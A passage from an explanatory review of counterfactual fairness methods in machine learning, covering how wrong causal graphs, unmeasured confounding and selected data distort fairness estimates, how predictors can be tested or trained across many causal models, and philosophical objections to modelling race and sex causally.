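|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow from A to X₂ | 0 | 0.5 | average predictions differ |
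| Constant shift assumed, but A also changes the spread | 0 | 4.8 on average | spreads differ |
| Unmeasured common cause of A and X | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| Records of admitted students only | 0 | 12 | no scores below the cut-off |

### Missing and reversed arrows

Some methods train a predictor with a penalty on its counterfactual gap, and a wrong arrow changes what the penalty measures. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, work this out for a model in which race (A) affects education (X₁), education affects salary (Y), and salary affects the type of car a person buys (X₂):

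$$X_1 = A + U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

The predictor of salary is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + cA, and its true gap is |w₁ + w₂ + c|.

| Working model | Gap that the penalty measures |
|---|---|
| Correct | \|w₁ + w₂ + c\| |
| Arrow from salary to car reversed | \|w₁ + c\| |
| Arrow from race to education missing | \|c\| |

In the model with the reversed arrow, the car is a cause of salary that race does not affect, so the penalty does not limit the car's weight. A predictor that returns X₂ alone has zero penalty but a true gap of 1. In the model with the missing arrow, race affects no feature, so the penalty measures the same thing as an attribute flip.

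Ma and colleagues then ran the comparison on simulated data. A takes four values, held by 50%, 40%, 5% and 5% of people, and affects X₁ much more strongly in the two small groups. They tested two existing methods, first with the true causal model and then with a false one. One method predicts from inferred background variables and from features that are non-descendants of A in the model it is given. The other uses every feature and penalises the gap. They always scored the methods on counterfactuals from the true model. The unfairness score is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses absolute instead of squared differences between quantiles, averaged over pairs of groups.

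| Method | Working model | Unfairness | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background variables and non-descendants | true | 3.07 | 1.34 |
| Background variables and non-descendants | arrows at X₂ reversed | 3.79 | 1.30 |
| Penalty on the gap | true | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| Penalty on the gap | arrows at X₂ reversed | 3.84 | 1.29 |
| CLAIRE | none supplied | 2.58 | 1.31 |

The false model made the methods 23% and 16% less fair. It also made them slightly more accurate, because X₂ contains information about the outcome. A developer who chose between the two working models by predictive accuracy would have chosen the false one.

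Omitting the arrow from A to X₁ increased unfairness most where A had a large effect. For the method that uses background variables, the distance between predictions rose from 1.10 to 1.24 for the two most common values of A, but from 2.55 to 3.62 for the most common value and one of the rare ones. Ma and colleagues chose this design because a model fitted mostly to the majority can easily miss an effect that is large only in a small group.

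Neither method's unfairness came near zero even with the true model, so the reversed arrows account for only about a fifth of the first method's unfairness. The rest probably arises because X₁ mixes U with a second noise term whose size depends on A, so U cannot be determined from a record.

CLAIRE, Ma and colleagues' own method, trains an autoencoder to produce encodings that are statistically unrelated to A, generates counterfactuals from them, and penalises differences between the two versions of a person. It beat both rivals here without being given a graph. But it assumes that nothing causes A, and it treats whatever is unrelated to A in the records as unaffected by A. An unmeasured common cause or selected data would also bias its counterfactuals.

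Wrong arrows often arise when an algorithm learns the causal graph from data. Zuo and colleagues repeated their ten-variable test with a partial graph that the GES (greedy equivalence search) algorithm learned from the simulated records, instead of one derived from the true graph. The average gap of the strict method, which uses only definite non-descendants of A, rose from zero to 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a predictor given every feature. The relaxed method's gap rose from 0.023 to 0.084, which they describe as a small change.

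Researchers can also misspecify the causal model deliberately. Valério and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with a binary A and two features, and trained classifiers on the features alone. When they correctly required their graph-learning algorithm to place A before both features, they estimated that 58% of the people whom a logistic regression refused in group 0 would have been accepted in group 1. When they dropped that requirement and forbade an arrow from A to X₁, the estimate fell to 0.4%, even though the classifier and data were the same. The 95% interval around the wrong estimate was only 0 to 6.7%, because it reflects disagreement among the graphs that the restriction allows and doesn't account for error in the restriction itself.

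### A common cause that nobody measured

If the records contain no sign of a common cause, a researcher can still ask how much harm one of a given strength would do. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, and trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues applied it to counterfactual fairness in 2019, in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their law school example, race affects students' earlier grades G and entrance test scores L, and G also affects L:

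$$G = g(A) + \varepsilon_G, \qquad L = h(A, G) + \varepsilon_L.$$

Model A is the working model, in which the two noise terms are independent. Model B, the reference model, has the same arrows, but its noise terms have a correlation p, which stands for the unmeasured common cause.

1. Fit the working model to the records.
2. Subtract its fitted values from each student's G and L, which leaves two estimated noise terms, ε̂.
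3. Train a predictor f of the first-year average on those noise terms. If the working model is true, f is counterfactually fair, because A does not affect its inputs.
4. Choose a value of p and fit the reference model to the same records.
5. Use the reference model to compute each student's counterfactual record under another race.
6. Treat the counterfactual record as the school would: subtract the working model's fitted values to get ε̂′, and apply f.
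7. Average the squared differences between the two predictions:

$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\hat\varepsilon_i) - f(\hat\varepsilon_i')\big)^2.$$

The researcher cannot determine p, the correlation between noise terms, from the records, so they set a limit on its size and look for the highest counterfactual unfairness (CFU) within that limit. With two noise terms, the highest CFU occurs when the correlation is at the limit. With three or more, some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if one noise term is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, that correlation cannot exceed 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to search for the set of correlations that produces the highest CFU. An expert then has to judge whether a common cause that strong is plausible.

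On the law school records, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as p moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations did less harm than positive ones. The pattern was similar on the second dataset, the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The task there was to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

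Kilbertus and colleagues also scored two baselines, a regression on all the variables and one on everything except race. Both scored worse than the fair predictor at every level of confounding shown, on both datasets. However, each baseline's score is the mean squared distance between its predictions and the fair predictor's for the same real people, not a counterfactual gap. The two measures can be far apart, as the original student model shows.

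| Predictor | Mean squared gap | Mean squared distance from the fair predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2X + 10A − 70 (all variables) | 100 | 25 |
| 1.5X − 32.5 (unaware) | 225 | 62.5 |
| 65 for everyone | 0 | 100 |

The distance understates the unfairness of the first two predictors and ranks the constant predictor last, even though it is perfectly fair. The baselines in the 2019 study may well be less fair than the corrected predictor, but this comparison does not show that they are.

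There is also a question about which common causes the analysis covers. In both experiments they link the features to one another, and not to race. Such a link can be harmless. Let U₁ and U₂ in the two-feature example have a correlation of 0.5. Regressing X₂ on A and X₁ then gives a coefficient of 0 for A, when the true direct effect is 1, and 1 for X₁, when the true effect is 0.5. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel:

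$$X_2 - X_1 = U_2 - 0.5\,U_1,$$

which A does not affect. A predictor built on this residual has no gap. The same cancellation occurs at any correlation if the noise is normal, the equation for the later feature has separate terms for A and the earlier feature, and the fit does not penalise large coefficients. Kilbertus and colleagues did use such a penalty, so some or all of the unfairness they measured may come from the fitting. They suspected a slight misspecification behind the initial jump and numerical instability behind the rise above 0.9.

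The wrong coefficients matter more to someone who objects only to direct effects of A, since the regression hides one here. For full counterfactual fairness, the dangerous case is a common cause of A and a feature. In the linear student model, the sensitivity analysis for that case fits on one line. If preparation U has a correlation r with group membership, a school that removes the whole difference between the groups' average scores gives every student a gap of

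$$2 \times \frac{r \times 5}{0.5} = 20r \text{ marks},$$

ignoring the sign, where 5 and 0.5 are the standard deviations of 5U and A, and 2 is the predictor's weight on the score. With a tolerance of one mark, the correction is safe only if r is at most 0.05.

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, lists two limits of the method, which covers only one type of confounding and assumes the form of the equations. Later work has also found that conclusions about causal fairness are sensitive to hidden causes. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, cite *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) as an example.

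### Data about selected people

A causal model can have the right arrows for a whole country and still give the wrong counterfactuals for the people in a dataset. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) traces this to the common assumptions that nothing causes the protected attribute A and that all the noise terms are independent. Together they imply ignorability, meaning that the features people would have under a given value of A have the same distribution in every group. In a drug trial, random assignment secures this. Among law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance test, and their grades would have the same distribution as those of the women who applied. But many of the men who applied in the 1950s would probably have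 had no college grades if they had been born female.

Birth sex is close to random in the general population, so ignorability is plausible there. (Fawkes and colleagues leave race out because they doubt that ignorability holds for it in any population.) Selection usually breaks it. They prove that a model with independent noise can give the right counterfactuals for selected people only if

$$\frac{q_{a'}(x)}{q_a(x)} = \frac{s_{a'}}{s_a}$$

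for every x, a and a′. Here $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$ are the shares of the two groups that enter the dataset. For people in group a with features x, $q_a(x)$ is the probability of entering it, and $q_{a'}(x)$ is the probability that they would have entered it with A set to a′. So if one group is half as likely as the other to enter the data, each kind of person in that group would have to be exactly twice as likely to enter it had they belonged to the other.

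The Adult dataset of American census records, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, breaks this rule. It includes everyone in the census sample who meets fixed criteria, such as earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets them is certain to be included, but women as a whole are only 0.475 times as likely to be included as men. The equation would require her probability of inclusion as a man to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1. No model with independent noise can therefore give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data, however well it fits. The proof does not establish how large the errors are, and they could be small for many people.

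According to Fawkes and colleagues, the people likely to lose most are those like a student who reaches law school despite a severe disability. She is probably exceptional, but the model's counterfactual for her looks like an average applicant without the disability. The law school that records only admitted students makes the same mistake. It estimates the effect of group at 3.8 points, so a student in group 1 who scored 65 gets a counterfactual score of 68.8 when the true one is 75. A predictor that is fair according to such a model satisfies demographic parity among the selected people, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing more.

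Arrest records have the same weakness. Loftus and colleagues compare two explanations for an association between race and drug use in police data. In one, race affects drug use. In the other, race and an unrecorded circumstance both affect whom the police record, but only the circumstance affects drug use. Suppose half of each group spend their evenings on the street, and 30% of those people use drugs, compared with 10% of everyone else. The police search people in group 1 at random, but in group 0 they search only people on the street. Among those searched, 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 use drugs. A method that learned from these records would correct for a ten-point effect of race on drug use, when race has no effect.

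A full census or a random sample of the population avoids the problem, but most fairness datasets include only people who applied, enrolled, borrowed or came to the attention of the police.

### Audits that rest on one estimated graph

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, Kim and Kim (2025) audited four datasets and relied on a single estimated causal model for each of three. For the American law students, they used an existing causal model. They found no existing model for students of the Open University in England, or for mathematics and Portuguese grades in two Portuguese secondary schools, so they estimated each graph with LiNGAM, which infers the direction of arrows by assuming linear equations and non-normal noise. They then deleted every arrow with a weight below 0.1 and trained the fair predictors on the features that were non-descendants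 of the protected attribute in the remaining graph.

Deleting weak arrows makes a causal graph easier to read, but weak effects can add up. If A raises each of ten features by 0.09 and all ten arrows are deleted, a predictor that sums the features has a counterfactual gap of 0.9, but a test using the trimmed graph will show no gap. Unless the researcher rescales the variables first, the units also affect which arrows fall below the cut-off. If a school stores test scores as fractions of 100, an effect of eight points becomes 0.08 and its arrow is deleted.

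In the Open University data, LiNGAM drew an arrow from gender to age. Gender does not determine age, so the association is more likely a selection effect, reflecting which men and women enrol. The cut-off removed the arrow and left both variables unconnected to the rest of the graph. Kim and Kim took this as support for an earlier finding that gender has no causal relationship with students' results.

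The mathematics data are the same 395 student records that Zuo and colleagues used in 2022. Gender affected four features in Zuo and colleagues' graph but ten in Kim and Kim's, including the students' two earlier grades in the course. Excluding all ten raised the error of a linear regression from 2.03 to 4.17 grade points, and Kim and Kim infer that performance depends heavily on gender. But excluding only gender left the error almost unchanged, at 2.01. Losing the earlier grades is enough to explain the rise, since they predict the final grade for boys and girls alike. If the linear model was right, subtracting gender's estimated effect from those grades would have been just as fair as excluding them and would have kept most of their information.

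The fairness scores also raise doubts about the Open University graph. The distance between the predictions for disabled and other students was 0.0342 for the unaware predictor and 0.0337 for the supposedly fair one. Kim and Kim suggest that disability has only a weak causal link to results. However, a predictor that uses only non-descendants of disability should show almost no difference between the groups if the noise is independent and nothing causes disability. The remaining difference could mean that the graph lacks an arrow from disability, or that another factor, such as age, affects both disability and results.

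Another causal discovery algorithm might have produced a different graph. Zanna and colleagues ran three on the same Adult records and looked for causal paths to salary. The PC algorithm found a direct path from sex and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found the direct path from sex, but no path from race. FCI, which allows for unmeasured common causes, found a fully directed path only from marital status. No path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs. An auditor who ran only GES could report that it found no path from race to salary, but could not conclude that race has no effect on salary.

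The choice of graph can reverse a finding. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares a benchmark graph for heart failure data with one learned by FCI. Under the learned graph, the direct effect of the protected attribute changed sign and shrank by a factor of about ten. All but one of the other variables changed from mediators of an indirect effect to sources of spurious association. The benchmark graph's estimates of the overall direct and indirect effects had standard deviations above 39%, compared with less than 10% for the learned graph. An auditor who preferred the more precise estimates would have chosen the learned graph, even though their precision does not show that the graph's arrows are correct.

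## How can a method be tested against many causal models?

When the right causal model is unknown, a researcher can run the same test under several reasonable ones. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023) argue in *Simulating counterfactuals* that a prediction rule should be fair under any reasonable causal model, so a rule that is unfair under one of them is not fair in general.

One failure is enough to refute the claim that a rule is fair under every reasonable model, but how much the failure matters depends on how believable the causal model used in that test is. A pass shows that the rule is fair only under the models the analyst tried.

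### Which models are reasonable?

Fitting the law school's records is too weak a test of whether a causal model is reasonable. The records fit every value of ρ, the correlation between a student's standings in the two groups, from 1, where she keeps her rank, to −1, where the order reverses. A predictor that is fair at both extremes can use only how far a student's score lies from her group's average, not whether it lies above or below. If the list of models also includes one with ρ strictly between −1 and 1, only constant predictions are fair under all of them.

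Every useful predictor therefore fails under some model that fits the records, so such a failure is not evidence against any particular predictor. The analyst has to use outside knowledge to rule models out. A model in which better preparation lowers scores in group 1 is absurd, so the school can dismiss it. The school cannot so easily dismiss a model in which luck matters more in group 1, and that model also makes the school's predictor, 2X + 20A − 75, unfair.

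### Simulating a person's counterfactuals

A list of reasonable models will usually include some in which an unrecorded variable affects several recorded ones. A person's record then leaves her background variables uncertain, and there is often no formula for their distribution. Karvanen and colleagues approximate it by simulation, given a fully specified model:

1. Draw many candidate sets of background variables.
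2. Take the recorded variables in causal order. For a continuous variable, find the value of its own noise term that makes the equation return the recorded value. The variable must increase strictly with that noise term, so at most one value works.
3. Weight each candidate by how probable the recorded value is given the candidate's other variables. Then draw a new set of candidates, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. For a categorical variable, draw only from the candidates that produce the recorded category.
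4. After the last recorded variable, change A and run the equations again with the surviving candidates.

The student in group 1 scored 65. In one model, her score is 60 + 3P + 4L, where P is preparation and L is luck. In group 0, it would have been 70 + 4P + 3L. The table shows three candidate pairs of values for P and L, with weights relative to a pair in which luck is exactly average.

| P, drawn at random | L, solved from the score | Weight | Score in group 0 |
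|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.14 | 72 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 73.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 75.5 |

The poorly prepared candidate needs a lot of luck to reach 65, so few copies of it are kept. With enough draws, the kept scores average 74.8, which is the exact answer for this model.

The procedure is a particle filter, a standard technique for estimating hidden quantities. Its error shrinks as the number of draws grows, and it needs many draws when a record has many continuous entries. Karvanen and colleagues tested it on random linear models for which they could calculate the correct distribution. In models with 50 variables, nine of them recorded, 1,000 draws gave on average 38% of the correct standard deviation, because a few candidates supplied nearly all the copies. A million draws gave 95%. An audit with too few draws would therefore understate how much a person's counterfactual predictions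 vary.

### The credit-scoring example

Karvanen and colleagues applied the algorithm to three simulated credit-scoring models, which predict the probability that a borrower will default. In their causal model, income, savings, education, job and ethnicity are among the direct causes of default, while gender affects default only indirectly. Address does not affect default but may act as a proxy for ethnicity. Five hidden variables each affect more than one recorded variable.

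The researchers simulated 1,000 applicants and computed each one's predicted risk under every combination of gender and ethnicity. The table gives the difference between an applicant's highest and lowest risk, in percentage points.

| Result | All variables | No gender or ethnicity | Only non-sensitive direct causes of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
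| Applicants with a difference below 1 point | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 57 | 25 | 0 |

For most applicants, gender and ethnicity hardly change the first predictor's estimate, but for at least one they change it by 57 points.

The third predictor could not have failed, because it uses only the non-sensitive direct causes of default, and Karvanen and colleagues use a path-specific definition of fairness that holds those causes at their recorded values. Under the definition of Kusner and colleagues, changing gender would also change any of those causes that gender affects, and the predictor would probably show a gap. Karvanen and colleagues note that their algorithm can run that test too, by no longer holding the direct causes fixed.

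The example also does not illustrate the argument for using many causal models, because it uses only one, the model that generated the training data.

### Training for several models at once

A developer can train a predictor to be fair under several causal models at once, instead of testing a finished predictor under each. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) aimed for approximate counterfactual fairness in several hand-written causal models. Valério and colleagues describe their approach as regularisation, which means adding a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error during training.

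Write $x'_j$ for the features a person would have with A set to a′ according to model j. A predictor f is approximately fair in all the models if

$$|f(x, a) - f(x'_j, a')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every model } j,$$

where ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. A training objective can enforce this softly by minimising

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \sum_j \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ |f(x,a) - f(x'_j,a')| - \varepsilon\big).$$

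A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Because the penalty is an average, some people's gaps may still exceed ε after training.

The student model shows what the constraint costs. Suppose one expert believes that belonging to group 1 lowers the entrance score by ten points. Another believes that it lowers the score by four, and that the other six points come from a cause that affects both group and score. Both accounts can fit the same records. A linear predictor with weight w on the score and c on A has gaps of |c − 10w| and |c − 4w| under the two models. Both gaps can be within ε only if

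$$w \le \frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

The table gives the lowest possible root mean squared error against the recorded exam marks.

| Tolerance ε, in marks | Largest weight on the score | Error if fair in both models | Error if fair in the ten-point model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With zero tolerance, the school must predict the same mark for everyone. Most of the accuracy lost at low tolerances comes from the experts' disagreement, since requiring fairness under only one model reduces accuracy much less. The limit on w is 2ε divided by the difference between the two estimated effects, so evidence that narrows this difference to three points would double the weight the school could give the score.

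A predictor can have a larger gap in reality than in any listed model if the list omits the true model. For example, if the true effect is 15 points, a predictor with w = 1 and c = 7 has a gap of 3 marks in both listed models but 8 in reality.

### Learning many graphs from the data

Valério and colleagues generate the models with a graph-learning algorithm, which they run on new datasets drawn with replacement from the training records. The analyst sets restrictions, such as a required causal order or a forbidden arrow. The algorithm often leaves the directions of some arrows undetermined, so the researchers list every graph consistent with its output. They fit equations to each graph, compute counterfactuals, and report the average switch rate with the interval that contains the middle 95% of results.

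In their simulation with a binary A and two features, the log-odds of a favourable outcome are 1.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ − 0.5. They trained the classifiers on 800 people, tested them on another 200, and resampled the training data 100 times. The switch rates below are for logistic regression. Each is the share of people refused in group 0 who would have been accepted had they been in group 1.

| Restriction | Number of graphs | Graph uncertainty, from 0 to 1 | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
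|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 21% | 0 to 60% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.37 | 58% | 50 to 67% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 300 | 0.83 | 18% | 0 to 59% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

(For the restriction on the arrow from A to X₂, the paper prints 100 graphs, but its uncertainty figure matches 300.)

Almost none of the graphs has a switch rate near the 21% average. The published counts and uncertainty scores fit a simple explanation. In 91 of the 100 resamples, the algorithm connected A to X₁ and X₁ to X₂ without determining the directions, which allows three graphs. In the other nine, it connected all three pairs, which allows six. A affects X₁ in 118 of the resulting 327 graphs, and the switch rate there is probably close to 58%. In nearly all the others, A affects neither feature and the rate is zero. An auditor would learn more from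 the separate rates for these two groups than from the average.

Forbidding the arrow from A to X₂ raises the uncertainty score from 0.77 to 0.83 but barely changes the switch rates. The score rises largely because it is an average over the arrows that appear in at least one graph. An arrow contributes 1 if it appears in half of the graphs and 0 if it appears in all or none. The arrow from A to X₂ appears in only 8% of the unrestricted graphs, so it pulls the average down. Removing it raises the average, although the sum of the contributions falls from 4.6 to 4.2.

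The restriction that forbids an arrow from A to X₁ gives the narrowest interval in the table. A and X₁ are associated in the records, so the algorithm draws an arrow from X₁ to A instead. In 200 of the 209 graphs, A then affects neither feature, so each person's counterfactual record equals her actual one and no decision switches. The restriction largely determines the result, so the interval is narrow whether or not the restriction is true.

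Resampling also cannot expose an assumption that every fitted model shares. Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes. They applied the method to court records from Broward County, Florida, which include scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They trained their own classifiers on the records without using race, required race, age and sex to come before the other variables, and fitted linear equations. Of the white defendants whom a classifier predicted would not reoffend, 27% to 42% would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black, depending on the classifier. For one classifier the interval ran from 28.8% to 28.8%, which reflects agreement among graphs that all exclude hidden common causes.

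### Bounds over models that fit the data

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows for hidden common causes and assumes no particular form for the equations. Partial identification means finding the range of answers consistent with the data, such as 40% to 100% for the share of applicants whose credit check depends on their group.

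Counting by hand works for two yes-or-no variables but soon becomes impractical with more. Rho and colleagues use the fact that people can differ in only a finite number of ways when all recorded variables are categorical. A hidden variable therefore needs only a limited number of values to reproduce both the records and the fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables linked through hidden common causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.

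The algorithm learns a set of graphs and discards those that contradict what the analyst knows. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly draws equations and a distribution of hidden variables that fit the records, and computes the fairness measure each time. The reported interval contains the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people and four yes-or-no variables, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values, even though the learned graph included two hidden common causes that the true graph lacked.

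Unlike worst-case bounds, these intervals depend on the prior, the weight the method gives to different models before it sees the data. In the credit check, a prior that spreads probability evenly over the possible shares would give a 95% interval of 41.5% to 98.5%. A prior that favours models in which few people change would move the interval down, and unlimited data would not remove the difference. Rho and colleagues note that the lowest and highest simulated values approximate the worst-case bounds, which suit an auditor who does not want to defend a prior.

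Rho and colleagues also studied the Florida records, but they audited the COMPAS score itself. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. In the graph the researchers settled on, no causal path leads from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero and the whole difference is spurious. The score therefore satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition because of the graph alone, before any sampling begins. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair.

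The audits by Valério and colleagues and by Rho and colleagues do not contradict each other, because they examined different predictors. However, the switch rates of 27% to 42% depend on race affecting variables such as the number of prior convictions, and would all be zero if race affected none of the classifiers' inputs.

The graph allows sex to have an effect, but the data only loosely constrain its size. For a woman with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, being male would have raised the probability of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. If the charge was a felony, the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 31.

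### Changing the counterfactuals and nothing else

Even a causal graph and unlimited experimental data do not determine how the outcomes a person would have in different groups are related. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) separates the choice of this relationship from the rest of the model.

De Lara illustrates the problem with a drug trial. Health after a dose t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 sin(πt/14). Alice takes a dose of 4 and her health is 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. How healthy would she have been with a dose of 6, for which the average is 9.7?

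| Assumption | Alice's health with a dose of 6 |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their rank | 6.9 |
| Ranks reverse between the two doses | 12.6 |
| Ranks have a correlation of 0.61 | 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 |

All three models have the same causal graph and predict the same results for every possible trial.

Changing this assumption in ordinary structural equations is awkward, because editing an equation often also changes the model's predictions for experiments. De Lara therefore builds counterfactuals in two steps. The analyst first estimates a function ψ that turns a standard normal score into an outcome with the right distribution for each value of the cause. The graph and the data determine this function. The analyst then chooses how a person's normal scores under different values of the cause are correlated, and no data can contradict that choice.

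For the law school, ψ turns a normal score e into 70 + 5e in group 0 and 60 + 5e in group 1, and the correlation between a student's two scores is ρ. With a tolerance of one mark for the average gap, the school can call the predictor 2X + 20A − 75 fair only if it believes ρ is at least 0.992. The school can repeat the calculation for any ρ without fitting another model.

Some sets of correlations are impossible. With three groups, for example, if ranks reverse between groups 1 and 2 and between groups 1 and 3, they must agree between groups 2 and 3.

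De Lara tested the approach on data about eligibility for the 401(k), an American workplace pension plan. Eligibility raises financial assets most for those who would have had the most without it if people are assumed to keep their rank, but the trend is reversed if ranks are assumed to reverse. De Lara concludes that researchers may believe the first pattern but cannot infer it from the data. He applies the same criticism to research on counterfactual fairness, which often assumes additive noise by default without discussing what this implies about individuals.

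The method requires a known graph with no hidden common causes. If either assumption is wrong, varying ρ will not reveal it.

### Searching for a model in which a practice fails

Developers also rely on general practices, such as leaving out the protected attribute. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) search for causal models in which such practices reduce fairness. Their program learns a partly directed graph from real records and lists every way of directing the remaining edges. For each resulting graph, it estimates 1,000 sets of weights and generates data, rejecting records that lie too far from the real ones. It then trains predictors with and without the practice. It focuses on the pair of graphs whose results differ most, and stops when the practice improves fairness under one graph and worsens it under the other.

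Monjezi and colleagues measure fairness by equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the predictor correctly identifies. In one graph learned from American census records, the direction of the arrow between gender and occupation was undetermined. With an arrow from gender to occupation, leaving out other features raised the difference by as much as 0.15 in some cases and lowered it in others. With the arrow reversed, leaving them out lowered the difference in every case tested. Leaving out gender itself reduced the difference by 0.13 under one graph and increased it under another.

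Across six datasets, two methods that adjust a predictor's decisions after training were unreliable in most cases. A logistic regression's settings had more stable effects on fairness. The program usually found a contradictory pair of graphs in about five minutes.

Graphs that differ only in arrows whose direction the data cannot determine can represent the same distribution of records. If both fitted models reproduced the records exactly, a predictor trained on data from either would have the same equal opportunity difference, apart from sampling error. These reversals must therefore come from imperfectly fitted equations, different weights or chance. They show that a practice is sensitive to small changes in the data, but not that its effect depends on the direction of causation. Counterfactual gaps do depend on that direction, even when the records are identical, so repeating the search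 with the gap as its measure would test counterfactual fairness more directly.

A search over thousands of datasets will also find some reversals by chance when a practice has almost no effect. Generating new data from the two graphs the search returns would show whether the reversal persists.

### What each approach varies

| Approach | What varies | What stays fixed | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
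| Testing under chosen models | whatever the analyst changes between models | the predictor | a failure counts as much as the model is believable; a pass covers only the models tried |
| Training for several models | the model, within a written list | the list and the tolerance | the predictor is approximately fair if a listed model is true and training met the tolerance |
| Graph uncertainty | the resampled data and the arrows | the restrictions, the form of the equations, and the absence of hidden common causes | how much the switch rate varies among graphs that satisfy the restrictions |
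| Partial identification | the equations and hidden variables | the permitted graphs, the categories and the prior | where the unfairness probably lies, given the prior |
| Counterfactual models | how a person's outcomes in different groups go together | the graph and every experimental prediction | how far the verdict depends on an untestable choice |
| Graph search | the direction of open arrows, and the weights | the other connections and the form of the equations | a reversal that persists shows the practice is unreliable; finding none does not show it is safe |

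A test that uses many different graphs may still make similar assumptions about individuals in all of them. For example, fitting linear equations with additive noise to hundreds of graphs sets ρ to 1 in every one. For the law school's predictor, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.9 does as much harm as misjudging the ten-point effect of group membership by 1.8 points.

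## Can a causal model of race or sex be true of real people?

In a simulation, the equations determine the score a student would have had in the other group. For a real student, researchers cannot learn that score from data. Some philosophers and legal scholars object more fundamentally that there may be no single such score.

### The constitutive objection

Some facts make a thing what it is without causing it. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule, because together they are one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race have this constitutive relation to many of the social patterns that causal graphs show as their effects. Their argument runs as follows:

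1. A causal model treats each arrow as a separate mechanism. An analyst can change one and leave the other arrows, and the meaning of every variable, as they were. This property is called modularity.
2. Social practices partly constitute sex as a category. They include expectations about which subjects suit men and women.
3. Changing one of those practices therefore changes the category itself.
4. So a causal model that shows sex as one variable and those practices as its separate effects is mistaken about what sex is.

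Religion is the clearest case. Suppose a causal graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in papal infallibility and infant baptism. Under modularity, an analyst could change the model so that every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass, and assume that Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing what Catholicism is, but if all Catholics stopped, the word "Catholicism" would mean something else.

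To show that sex is similar, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejections are irrational and perhaps cruel, but they lack the special wrong of discrimination because attached earlobes have no social meaning. Attached earlobes would gain a social meaning if schools steered people who had them away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the steering would then be part of what it is to belong to the category.

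That conclusion is open to doubt. The example shows that a trait needs protection only when society attaches consequences to it, but those consequences could still be effects of the trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that discrimination law does not protect the trait by itself.

The objection is strongest against measures of direct effects, which change sex and hold its supposed effects fixed. In the Berkeley case, such a measure estimates how the university would treat women if they applied to the same departments as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this estimate helps anyone judge admissions in a world where people associate mathematics with men.

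Counterfactual fairness lets the choice of department change along with sex, so it doesn't need to separate the two in this way. It also changes only one student's group at a time, which would leave the society that lowers group 1's scores by ten points much the same. If every student had belonged to group 0, there would be no group 1 to put at a disadvantage, and the equation for the score might no longer hold. But the analyst still has to decide what belongs to A, what A causes, and what stays fixed.

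### Which version of the person?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what someone means by saying that Nora, a Latina applicant, would have got in had she not been Latina. They consider three views of race:

- Race is a biological trait that people inherit from ancestors in a particular region.
- Races do not exist.
- Race is a social position that history and power created, and the concept is worth keeping in order to fight injustice.

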